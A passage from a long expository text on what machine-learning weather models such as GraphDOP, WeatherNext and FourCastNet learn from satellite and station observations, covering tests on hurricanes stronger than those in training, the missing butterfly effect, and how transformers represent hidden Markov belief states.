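Lean and colleagues trained GraphDOP on readings from January 2013 to June 2022 and tested it on January 2023. They began with cloud, which three of their instruments record differently. IASI, an infrared sounder, gives low brightness temperatures over high cloud because the cloud tops are cold. AVHRR, a satellite camera, measures reflected sunlight, so clouds look bright. Weather stations report how much of the sky is covered, sometimes from a human observer's estimate.

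In a forecast starting on 12 January, the predictions for all three showed the same cloud patterns, even in the South Pacific, where stations rarely report cloud. The network could not have produced the sunlight images by copying earlier ones, because the places in daylight during the forecast had been dark 12 hours before. The forecast had some faults, including patches of implausibly clear sky over the western United States and North Africa in the station predictions.

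The researchers conclude that the latent state contains a single representation of cloud that all the decoders use. Agreement between the predictions alone does not establish this, because three accurate predictions of the same sky will match even if the network computes them separately. The South Pacific result is better evidence, since the network had to apply what it learned near weather stations to a region with almost none. A more direct test would be to alter the latent state until a cloud disappeared from the IASI prediction, then check whether it also disappeared from the other two.

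The second experiment concerned viewing angle. A sounder such as ATMS scans from side to side, and near the edges of the scan it views the atmosphere at a slant. More of the radiation from low altitudes is then absorbed, so the reading reflects higher air, which is usually colder. In one ATMS channel, this lowers the reading by about 10 K, which can be much more than differences due to weather. GraphDOP reproduced the effect with a typical error of about 0.2 K at both the centre and the edge. When the researchers set the viewing angle to zero for every predicted reading, the effect disappeared and contrasts between warm and cold air masses became visible.

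The resulting map shows what the satellite would record if it were directly above every place at once. No such map existed in the training data, and Lean and colleagues present the result as generalisation to new situations. The generalisation is modest, though, because the satellite's track shifts from one orbit to the next, so the network had probably seen most regions from almost directly above at some point. They also leave open whether the network applies one average correction for each angle or works out the effect from the temperatures at different heights. Testing it on days when temperature changes unusually with height could show which it does.

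Another effect of viewing geometry in the camera images is sunglint, the bright stripes that appear where the sea reflects sunlight straight at the satellite. These stripes can be as bright as cloud. GraphDOP predicted them at the right latitude in the AVHRR images, but its station predictions did not show cloud there. It had therefore learned that brightness can come from the position of the sun and satellite as well as from the weather. A text-trained model has a harder task, because no single angle can describe how writers distort what they record.

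### Pressure and wind from infrared images

In a separate experiment, Lean and colleagues trained a version of GraphDOP whose only inputs were infrared images from Europe's Meteosat satellites. The satellites stay above the equator at zero longitude, so they always see the same side of the Earth. Their infrared channels respond to cloud, humidity and surface temperature, but not directly to air pressure at sea level.

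For 6 January 2023, the network nevertheless located a deep low-pressure system south of Iceland and estimated its depth quite accurately. It also predicted the warm and cold air wrapping around the centre, and the position and strength of the jet stream, a band of fast wind high in the atmosphere. The researchers checked these results against ECMWF's own analysis.

Outside the satellites' view, the predictions lost their detail. They missed deep low-pressure systems in the North Pacific, and their errors across January rose to about those of climatology, the long-term average weather. Beyond the view, the predictions kept some skill only in a strip just past its edge, between about 70° and 100° east. Weather at these latitudes generally moves from west to east, so the network could use observations from upstream. The difference in accuracy inside and outside the view shows that the network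 was using the images and not just reproducing typical January weather. As in neutron unfolding, the results depended on patterns from the training data wherever the readings gave no information.

The main qualification is that the network was also trained to predict pressure, temperature and wind as measured by stations, ships, buoys and balloons around the world, although its only input was images. It was therefore shown what to infer, like the unfolding networks that trained on sphere readings paired with known spectra. The experiment shows that infrared images contain a great deal of information about pressure and wind, and that a network can learn to extract it from examples. It does not show that a network trained only to predict the next image would represent pressure.

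Dravilas, Stoicescu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Weather Fronts from Satellite Observations*, provide some evidence on what a network represents beyond what it was trained to predict. They trained one to find fronts, the boundaries between air masses, in infrared images, using charts drawn by the UK Met Office as the correct answers. They then used linear probes to predict temperature and wind, which were not training targets, from the network's internal activity. The probes accounted for 88% of the variation in temperature but only 23% of the variation in low-level wind.

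They also probed a random, untrained network for comparison, as Li and colleagues recommend. Those probes accounted for 69% of the variation in temperature and 5% of the variation in wind. Most of the temperature result therefore came from information that was already easy to read from the images. Even after training, a linear probe could not recover most of the variation in wind. When the researchers added ERA5 data to the inputs, the network's score for finding fronts rose from 0.402 to 0.575, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the moisture or wind data with values from another date reduced the score far more than replacing temperature or pressure.

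The training targets may not be the only reason this result differs from GraphDOP's. GraphDOP received 12 hours of images, which show clouds moving, whereas the front detector received data from a single moment. The jet stream is also much higher than the winds Dravilas and colleagues probed. Lean and colleagues do not know whether their network tracks clouds from image to image or infers wind from their shapes.

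### Following a storm

To forecast further ahead, a network also needs a rule for how the atmosphere changes. Lean and colleagues tested the full-instrument version of GraphDOP on a storm that began as a small disturbance off Newfoundland on 4 January 2023. Its central pressure fell by around 50 hPa in two days, to below 960 hPa. GraphDOP's forecast from 4 January captured the storm's position and strength well, though it made a smaller system near Ireland slightly too weak.

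Small disturbances do not always grow into storms, so extending the initial pattern forward would not have produced this forecast. The researchers say the forecast confirms that the network learned the complex dynamics behind such storms. But this is one selected case, and the nine years of training data contain many Atlantic storms that developed in a similar way. The forecast is good evidence that the learned rule works in familiar conditions. Showing that the network recovered the underlying process requires more evidence, such as correct forecasts of hurricanes stronger than any in the training data.

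Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, examined how a smaller version of the network makes its forecasts by calculating how much a predicted value would change if each input reading changed slightly. For a storm that reached Ireland on 8 November 2022, the 24-hour forecast of surface pressure there depended mainly on humidity readings slightly to the west, where the storm was at the time. Forecasts made two and three days ahead depended on readings further west, around the low-pressure systems of those days. One would expect this pattern from a network that moves weather systems across the map, but Laloyaux and colleagues call their account of the mechanism speculative.

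The same method shows how much GraphDOP relies on direct measurements. When it forecast balloon measurements 12 hours ahead, the most useful inputs were mainly earlier balloon measurements of the same quantity at the same height. Microwave satellite readings became more important at 36 hours. For temperatures at balloon stations around the Antarctic coast, the balloons' own temperature readings accounted for about 3% of the total effect on the forecast error one day ahead, compared with 2% for one IASI channel. Four days ahead, the balloon readings accounted for about 0.5% and the IASI channel for about 3%. The satellite readings therefore matter most at longer range and where direct measurements are scarce.

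Two channels of the ATMS satellite instrument made the 12-hour forecasts worse on average. Both channels mix signals from the surface and the air, and Laloyaux and colleagues suggest that this mixture is harder for the network to interpret.

### Ocean, ice and land

Standard forecasting systems use separate models for the air, ocean, ice and land, and programmers must specify how these exchange heat, water and momentum. GraphDOP represents all of them in one latent state. In *Learning Coupled Earth System Dynamics with GraphDOP* (2025), ECMWF researchers examined whether GraphDOP could learn the exchanges from instrument readings. They trained it on data from 2000 to 2020 and tested it on three events from 2022.

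The most informative case was a rapid freeze in the Arctic in October. The training data contained no measurements labelled as sea ice, but it included microwave readings, in which ice appears warmer than open water because it emits microwaves more efficiently. Starting from 12 hours of readings on 20 October, GraphDOP predicted how the microwave readings would change over ten days. The forecast captured the overall spread of ice in the Laptev and East Siberian Seas and in northern Baffin Bay, and compared well with a separate ocean reanalysis. It also had clear regional errors, with too little ice in the eastern East Siberian Sea and in Baffin Bay and too much in the Kara Sea.

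This partly answers the objection to the Meteosat experiment, because here the network had no direct measurements of the hidden quantity to learn from. But the network predicted brightness temperatures, and the researchers inferred the ice from them. The freeze along the Siberian coast also follows a similar pattern every autumn, so the network could have predicted some of it from the date. The evidence would be stronger if a probe on the latent state recovered ice concentration better than a probe on the raw readings did.

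The other events were Hurricane Ian, whose winds cooled the sea surface by mixing the water, and a severe European heatwave. In both cases, the training data included direct measurements of the relevant temperatures, from buoys at sea and stations on land.

Reanalysis-trained models can also learn such connections. An ECMWF prototype mentioned in the same paper reduced wave heights under sea ice even though it had no explicit representation of ice. It may have learned this from the physics-based wave model that supplied its training data. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that adding waves to such a model did not change the accuracy of its upper-air forecasts.

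### Forecast scores

Selected events cannot show how accurate GraphDOP is in general. In *AI-DOP*, a January 2026 article in ECMWF's newsletter, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compare GraphDOP with the centre's physics-based Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). They scored both at the same resolution against observations from June 2022. The table gives the results for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

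| Forecast | First day or so | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 m above ground | GraphDOP better, with an initial error of 1.8 K against 2.4 K | Equal by day 4 |
| Wind 10 m above ground | GraphDOP better | GraphDOP better up to day 10 |
| Temperature, wind and pressure patterns higher up | About equal for 24 to 36 hours | IFS better |

GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter, which the researchers attribute partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow. In slides from April 2026, Boucher and colleagues report that GraphDOP now forecasts the upper air better than the IFS at 12 hours, but that its errors still grow faster than the IFS's. An early version runs every day and delivers its forecast ten minutes after the last observations arrive.

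The surface scores probably overstate how well GraphDOP represents the atmosphere. It trains on station readings, so it can learn how they differ from the average over a grid square, which is closer to what the IFS calculates. Local adjustment can change which model scores better, as *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) shows by comparing the IFS with AIFS, ECMWF's reanalysis-trained model, on wind near the ground. The raw IFS forecasts were ahead in every region and at every lead time, but after statistical correction against past station readings, AIFS was ahead in the tropics.

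In the upper air, AI models trained on reanalysis still have an advantage over those trained on instrument readings alone. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS, in operation since February 2025, outperforms the IFS for the vast majority of variables and lead times. GraphDOP falls behind the IFS after a day or two, so it is very likely behind AIFS as well.

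Part of the difficulty is estimating the starting state. *HealDA* (2026) describes a network that turns observations into an analysis, from which a separate AI model makes the forecast. The forecast error in the pressure pattern about 5 km up was 43% higher than that of the IFS ensemble, a set of physics-based forecasts, at one day ahead and 16% higher at five days. Better use of observations could bring large gains. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better starting states could extend useful forecasts by four to five days, and better models by one or two. They also say that ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations.

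### Combining reanalysis with raw readings

Google's WeatherNext 3 trains on reanalysis and ECMWF analyses, and also on satellite images, rainfall estimates and station readings. Each forecast starts from an analysis and several hours of more recent satellite images, so the model can produce a new forecast every hour instead of every six. In a six-week test in July and August 2026, Rasp and colleagues found that its upper-air forecasts were about 10% better on average than those of the AIFS ensemble during the first week.

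Its results also show that what a model learns depends heavily on which record it is trained to predict. One output predicts temperature at weather stations, and its short-range error was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, even at stations that Google had left out of training. Two other outputs each predict a different satellite-based estimate of rainfall. The one trained on NASA's estimates was more accurate than the other when both were compared with NASA's estimates, but less accurate when both were compared with ground-based radar, because it had also learned errors in NASA's estimates.

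With station readings alone, early versions of the temperature forecasts had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and parts of the high-latitude oceans. Rasp and colleagues greatly reduced these biases by adding 2,000 artificial stations at random locations for every hour of training data, with temperatures taken from ERA5 and ECMWF's physics-based system.

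## Predicting hurricanes stronger than those in the training data

Hurricanes allow a stricter test of a learned rule than the Atlantic storm that GraphDOP forecast. The strongest hurricanes are rare, and researchers can remove them from a model's training data and then test whether the model can forecast one. The result is easy to misread, though, because most AI weather models underestimate a hurricane's strength even when their training data includes similar ones.

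Tropical cyclones are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific and typhoons in the western Pacific. A storm's intensity is its highest wind speed, which American forecasters average over one minute. A hurricane has winds of at least 64 knots, and Category 5, the top class, starts at 137 knots, or about 250 km/h.

### Estimating wind from cloud tops

Aircraft fly into many Atlantic hurricanes to measure the wind, but seldom into storms elsewhere. For most of the world's storms, forecasters estimate the wind from satellite images, using a technique that the meteorologist Vernon Dvorak developed in the 1970s. An analyst compares the storm's clouds with standard patterns, noting for example how far a curved band wraps round the centre. If the storm has an eye, the analyst also compares its infrared temperature with that of the surrounding ring of cloud. A warm eye in a very cold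 ring indicates a strong storm, because vigorous thunderstorms push the cloud tops up into colder air while sinking air warms and clears the centre. The result is a number between 1 and 8, which a table converts to a wind speed. A 4 corresponds to 65 knots and a 6 to 115. The estimates typically differ from aircraft measurements by about 10 knots.

The damaging winds blow many kilometres below the cloud tops, and the two are only loosely related. A sheet of high cloud can hide an eye that has already formed. Clouds also tend to decay before the wind does, so Dvorak's rules wait some hours after the pattern starts to weaken before lowering the wind estimate. Two storms that look identical can therefore have different winds, and an analyst may need earlier images to tell them apart, just as a series of readings was needed to locate the point on the circle.

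Rainfall estimates have the same problem. In *LangRetrieval*, Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026) try to use satellite images to reconstruct what a ground radar would show. They point out that nearly identical cloud tops can lie above very different amounts of rain. For example, thin, harmless cirrus can resemble the spreading top of a thunderstorm. A network trained to match the radar pixel by pixel averages over the possibilities, so it underestimates the intensity of the strongest storm cores.

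Much of what controls a hurricane's future strength is also invisible from above. According to *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026), intensity change depends mainly on the energy available from the ocean and on how air temperature varies with height. Winds that change with height can keep a storm from strengthening by letting in dry air, as can cold water welling up beneath it.

After a storm, agencies combine the evidence into a "best track", a record of the storm's position and intensity every six hours. The IBTrACS archive collects these records worldwide, and researchers use it to train and test AI models. Outside the Atlantic, many of the archive's wind speeds are Dvorak estimates. The answers treated as correct in training and testing are therefore partly inferred from the same kind of indirect evidence, as were the neutron spectra produced by earlier unfolding.

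### Why most AI models make hurricanes too weak

Reanalysis also underestimates a hurricane's strongest winds. They blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and ERA5's grid points are about 31 km apart, so the grid smooths the ring out. For typhoons from 2024, *3DTCR* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that peak winds in ERA5 were on average 15.4 m/s (30 knots) below those in IBTrACS. Forecasts by FuXi, an AI model trained on ERA5, were 17.1 m/s too low. Most of FuXi's error was therefore already in its training data.

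Training a model to minimize squared error can smooth the winds further. Suppose a storm with 60 m/s winds is equally likely to be in either of two places tomorrow, and the air is otherwise calm. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error has winds of 30 m/s in both places. It shows two weak storms, although there will be only one strong storm. Models that generate many possible forecasts avoid this, because each forecast can put a full-strength storm in a single place.

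At ECMWF, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) left the centre's reanalysis-trained model, AIFS, unchanged and trained a second program to predict its intensity errors (*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*). They trained the program on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on storms from 2025. AIFS's winds were almost 29 knots too low on average, and the correction reduced this to about 2 knots. For storms that strengthened by at least 30 knots in a day, which forecasters call rapid intensification, the typical error fell from around 70 knots to 23.

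The correction program receives only AIFS's own forecast, including the temperature, humidity and wind around the storm. The uncorrected forecast must therefore already have contained much of the information needed to tell strong storms from weak ones, but AIFS lacked a good observation operator for converting its smoothed storm into a real wind speed.

### WeatherNext Cyclones and the 2025 season

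Google DeepMind built the conversion into the forecasting model. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model trained on about 20 terabytes of gridded weather data and about 10 megabytes of IBTrACS records covering nearly 5,000 storms. At each six-hour step, it predicts the weather on a grid with points about 28 km apart, along with maps of where a cyclone's centre is likely to be and how strong its winds are. The storm records are only training targets, so the model has to infer a storm's intensity from the coarse weather around it.

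In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the AI model's average position error five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ensemble's error reached 230 km after about 3.75 days, so the AI model had a lead of just over 30 hours. Its three-day intensity forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, an American physics-based model that simulates hurricanes in fine detail. Part of that margin comes from averaging, since the mean of many forecasts has a systematic advantage over a single forecast such as HAFS's, as Alet and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement. They also adjusted the forecasts using the latest observations of each storm, as hurricane forecasters normally do.

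Meteorologists had generally thought that good intensity forecasts required a fine grid. The success of WeatherNext Cyclones suggests that the large-scale weather contains more information about a storm's core than they had assumed. Training on the storm records also improved the position forecasts, by the equivalent of about six hours of lead time at long range.

A version of the model ran live during the 2025 hurricane season, which produced three Category 5 hurricanes in the Atlantic. The US National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's model slightly outperformed the centre's official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The official forecasts beat every other model in the comparison. For intensity, the Miami television station Local 10 reports in *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast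 game* that Google's model beat the official forecasts at most lead times, while AIFS did no better than a simple baseline that ignores the current weather. Human forecasters still predicted rapid intensification better than the models.

Google's lead in forecasting hurricane tracks has since grown. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, up to 6 September 2026, Google's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, while its intensity forecasts were about as accurate.

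Alet and colleagues write that their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. The results do challenge it for the kinds of extreme events the model trained on. Several Category 5 storms form worldwide in a typical year, so IBTrACS contains many examples, and forecasting another one well does not require extrapolation.

### Removing the strongest storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Nobody can check a forecast of a storm that has never happened, so they had the model forecast real storms after deleting similar ones from its training data.

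The researchers used FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the global weather six hours ahead and then feeds its prediction back in to forecast further. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. They trained five networks on each of five training sets drawn from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015, starting each network from different random values. All the networks forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

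| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | Similar to Full |
| No strong cyclones | All times with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also a quarter of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | The same, but only for that ocean | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms there |
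| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | The same, but only for that ocean | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms there |

Networks trained without strong cyclones could predict a storm's first day of strengthening. As the storm's real pressure approached 988 hPa, the predicted strengthening slowed sharply. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than that, the networks predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

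Nothing else about these networks would have warned a forecaster, because they predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the networks trained on all the data. A storm's path depends mostly on the large-scale winds that carry it, and those winds are not unusual.

The networks had trained on plenty of storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these were outside the tropics. Such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water. The link between low pressure and strong wind is also much less consistent in storms outside the tropics. Training on them did not help the networks predict hurricanes, so the low-pressure examples had to come from storms that work in a similar way to hurricanes.

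Strong cyclones in another ocean did help. The networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones predicted strengthening for every test storm there, and for 3 of the 13 storms they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. The inputs implicitly reveal location, so the networks could have learned that pressures in the western Pacific never fall below 988 hPa, but they instead applied what they had learned about strong storms elsewhere.

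### Checking a known physical law

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the predicted storms obey gradient-wind balance. Away from the surface, the inward push from the pressure difference in a tropical cyclone approximately balances the outward forces on the circling air:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*.

Here *Z* is the height at which the air has a given pressure, *r* is the distance from the centre, *V* is the wind speed, *g* is gravitational acceleration, and *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation. At 20° latitude and 50 km from the centre, this height must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre outwards for a wind of 50 m/s, and by about 21 metres per kilometre for a wind of 100 m/s. A learner that had found this law in weaker storms could apply it to stronger ones.

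Storms in ERA5 satisfy the law. In FourCastNet's forecasts, the balance broke down within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones. The networks trained on the full data therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly well even though their forecasts violated one of the main laws that govern such storms. The networks trained without strong cyclones must have failed for another reason, since their storms were not noticeably less balanced.

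Newer models may represent such relationships better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 cyclones using three models that generate many possible forecasts. One of them, FGN, uses the same kind of network as WeatherNext Cyclones. It gave better probabilities for the storm's position than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that the researchers could compare. The winds on its maps were still too weak, but once the researchers removed differences in overall strength, the relationship between peak wind and lowest pressure matched that in ECMWF's operational analyses. FGN's training objective scores each variable at each location separately, so it does not directly reward the correct relationship. But this test is less strict than checking gradient-wind balance, because it uses only two numbers from each storm.

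### Responses to artificial disturbances

Another way to test a learned rule is to disturb the starting conditions and compare the response with what physics predicts. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam did this with Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI model. They added localised disturbances unlike anything in its training data, including a patch of steady heating in the tropics, and the model responded realistically. Sun and colleagues count this as evidence that such models learn some dynamics rather than only memorising patterns, but note that the disturbances were not extreme.

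Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, have since searched for small changes to a weather model's starting conditions that produce an extreme storm. They calculated how each starting value affects the outcome and adjusted the values step by step. Small changes turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's into the US East Coast in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The search shows that a model can produce a storm outside the historical record, but not that the atmosphere would do so from the same starting conditions. Running a separate physics-based model from those conditions would be a useful check.

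AI models respond less realistically to very small disturbances. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather lacks the butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, the smallest errors grow fastest, because they begin in small, short-lived features and spread to larger ones. Making the starting measurements more precise therefore extends the forecast by less and less. In Pangu-Weather, small errors grew at the same slow rate as larger ones. If errors of every size doubled every two days, for example, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by about 20 days. Selz and Craig later found that small errors also grow too slowly in AI models that generate many possible forecasts.

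Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the missing butterfly effect on coarse training data rather than the training objective. The objective had been suspected because a model trained to predict an average might suppress small differences. They used a simplified system called Lorenz 96, in which 8 slowly changing numbers interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow numbers, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. Networks with the same design and objective, trained on all the numbers at every time step, showed rapid error growth like that of the true equations, but their forecasts of the slow numbers were about seven times less accurate.

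The same pattern appeared in the published versions of Pangu-Weather. The version that advances 24 hours at a time made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that advances one hour at a time, errors grew more as they do in the butterfly effect, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version feeds its output back in 24 times as often and adds small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains. In Lorenz 96, networks trained on the slow numbers alone mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so the number of steps cannot fully explain the pattern.

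Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. Friction and mixing erase information about the past, so a physics-based calculation run in reverse quickly becomes unstable. A network trained on ERA5 still made usefully accurate predictions up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days forward.

These networks appear to have learned how large-scale weather usually evolves, including the average effect of small features missing from the data. This lets them forecast next week's weather very well, but they mispredict how much a tiny disturbance matters, and ordinary forecast scores can't be used to detect that error.

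### Missing examples, smoothing or a wrong rule

A forecast that is too weak could result from a lack of strong examples, a training objective that favours smooth forecasts, or a wrong rule for how storms develop. In the withheld-storm experiment, the missing examples made the difference. All the networks had the same design and objective, so smoothing alone cannot explain why only those trained without strong cyclones failed so badly. The random removal shows that the smaller amount of data was not responsible either.

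Smoothing matters more in a study of the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Averaged over an area 100 km across, 60 mm fell in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum of 33 mm in the models' training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that FuXi predicted only about 25 mm five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. Rarity cannot explain the difference, because the event was equally rare in both cases. The researchers attribute most of the five-day error to the loss of fine detail in FuXi's forecasts as they run further ahead.

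Google's GraphCast predicted more than 50 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead. To find out how it did this, researchers trained it further on altered data in which similar storms elsewhere never brought more than 30 mm of rain in 12 hours. The retrained model's forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. The researchers conclude that GraphCast had learned from heavier rain in other regions rather than extrapolating from lighter rain in Dubai.

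The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. Capping the rain pairs very moist, stormy air with a false rainfall total, so even a model that had learned the correct rule would have changed it to fit the false data. Deleting the storms, as in the hurricane experiment, is a fairer test of extrapolation because it only removes examples.

FourCastNet's failure to predict strong storms after they were removed from its training data has two possible explanations. Weak storms may not contain enough information to determine how strong ones behave, just as a stone falling one metre reveals little about air resistance. Or they may contain enough, but FourCastNet learned a rule that works only for weak storms. It produced unbalanced winds even when its training data included strong storms, which shows that it had not fully learned the physics, but not whether a better model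 could have learned how strong storms behave from weak ones alone.

Training a different kind of model on the same reduced data could help separate these possibilities. One candidate is NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with neural networks. If it forecast the strong storms left out of training, the weak storms plus those equations would be enough. The equations would be unnecessary if a purely data-driven network also succeeded. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail as FourCastNet did, because those models learn in much the same way. But their hurricane experiment tested only FourCastNet, which they chose partly because it needs relatively little compute to train.

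They also suggest using physics-based models to simulate storms stronger than any on record and adding these simulations to the training data. This could make forecasts safer, but it would not show that a network can extrapolate, because the strong storms would then be part of its training data.

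## What next-symbol prediction recovers from a known hidden process

The hurricane experiment left open whether the failure came from the training data or the network. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by writing the hidden process themselves. They then know what the data can determine and can compare a network's internal activity with the best possible inference from the same data.

Many of these experiments use hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that is always in one of several states. At each step it stays in its current state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. It then emits a symbol, with probabilities that depend on the resulting state. An observer sees only the symbols, so the emission probabilities act as the observation operator.

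### Keeping track of an unseen state

Suppose a machine has two states and stays in the same one 90% of the time. Its usual symbol is A in state 1 and B in state 2, and it emits the usual symbol 80% of the time. The symbols never reveal the state for certain. The best an observer can do is keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given all the symbols so far. When a symbol *x* arrives, the belief in state *j* becomes

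*b*′(*j*) = P(*x* | *j*) Σᵢ P(*j* | *i*) *b*(*i*) / P(*x*).

The sum accounts for the machine's possible move from each state *i*, and the factor P(*x* | *j*) gives more weight to states more likely to emit *x*. Dividing by P(*x*), the total of the numerator over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Before any symbols arrive, the belief in state 1 is 0.5. One A raises it to 0.80. The machine may then switch states, which lowers the belief to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74. A second A raises it to 0.592 / (0.592 + 0.052), or about 0.92. The belief stays below 0.97 no matter how many more A's arrive, because the machine may have switched states just before the latest one.

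| Symbols so far | Belief in state 1 | Chance that the next symbol is A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| A, A | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| A, B | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| B, A | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The last two rows contain the same symbols but give different forecasts, so a forecast can't be based only on the number of A's and B's. The belief state is sufficient because it contains everything in the past symbols that helps to predict future ones. Predicting the machine is harder than running it, because the machine has only two states while the belief can take infinitely many values.

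### A fractal inside a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network trained only to predict the next symbol would represent these beliefs. Their main process, Mess3, resembles the example above but has three states. It stays in the same state 90% of the time and moves to each of the other two 5% of the time. Each state has its own symbol, A, B or C, which it emits 85% of the time.

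A belief about which of three states a process is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each symbol moves every point by its own rule. For example, an observer who was certain of state 2 and then received an A should give state 1 a probability of about 37%. The rule for A squeezes the whole triangle into a distorted copy near the corner for state 1, with about a third of the area. The rules for B and C do the same near the other corners. Applying the three rules in every possible order produces copies within copies, so the possible beliefs form a fractal.

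The researchers trained a small transformer on sequences of ten symbols. Its final layer held 64 numbers at each position. The researchers fitted a linear probe that converted these numbers into three probabilities, and the resulting points reproduced the fractal closely.

A probe that takes 64 numbers as input might find a pattern that the network had not learned, so the experiment included several controls. The fractal was missing early in training and emerged gradually. A probe fitted to 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences kept the fractal but broke its connection with the symbols, and the probe then placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

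These controls do not test unfamiliar sequences. Only 59,049 sequences of ten symbols are possible, and the network trained on about 64 million samples, so nearly all of them had appeared in training. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) reports such a test, in which a transformer trained on hidden Markov sequences of 20 symbols was tested on sequences of up to 50. Its error grew smoothly with length and did not jump after the twentieth symbol, which suggests that it had learned a reusable update rather than a separate answer for each position.

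Another weakness of Mess3 as a test is that each belief about its state implies different probabilities for the next symbol, so a network that represented only those probabilities would contain much the same information as one that represented the beliefs. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose one observer knows that the first random bit comes next, while another has seen the first and knows that the second comes next. Both give the next bit a 50% chance of being 1, but once they see it, only the second observer can predict the following bit with certainty.

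The network represented such cases differently. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while differences in next-bit probabilities accounted for only 31%. This is the stronger result because it shows that the network retained information it would need only later. No single layer contained the whole arrangement, so the probe could recover it only from the combined activity of all the layers.

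### How attention computes the update

Shai and colleagues did not establish how the network computes its beliefs. In the formula, each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention layers form a weighted sum of information from earlier positions.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the closest equivalent that attention can compute. It adds up the shifts in belief that each symbol so far would cause on its own. In the two-state example, the latest A raises the belief by 0.30. An A one step earlier raises it by 0.24, because each transition shrinks a symbol's influence by a factor of 0.8. Adding both shifts to the starting belief of 0.5 gives 1.04, which is not a possible probability. The correct belief is 0.92.

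They found this kind of sum in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activity formed a fractal that matched the sums but differed from the true beliefs. The next part of the network, which works on each position separately, bent this fractal into nearly the shape of the true beliefs. A linear probe on the raw symbols could only add up separate contributions, so it would miss this last correction. That largely answers Li and colleagues' question about whether an equally simple probe would work on the input.

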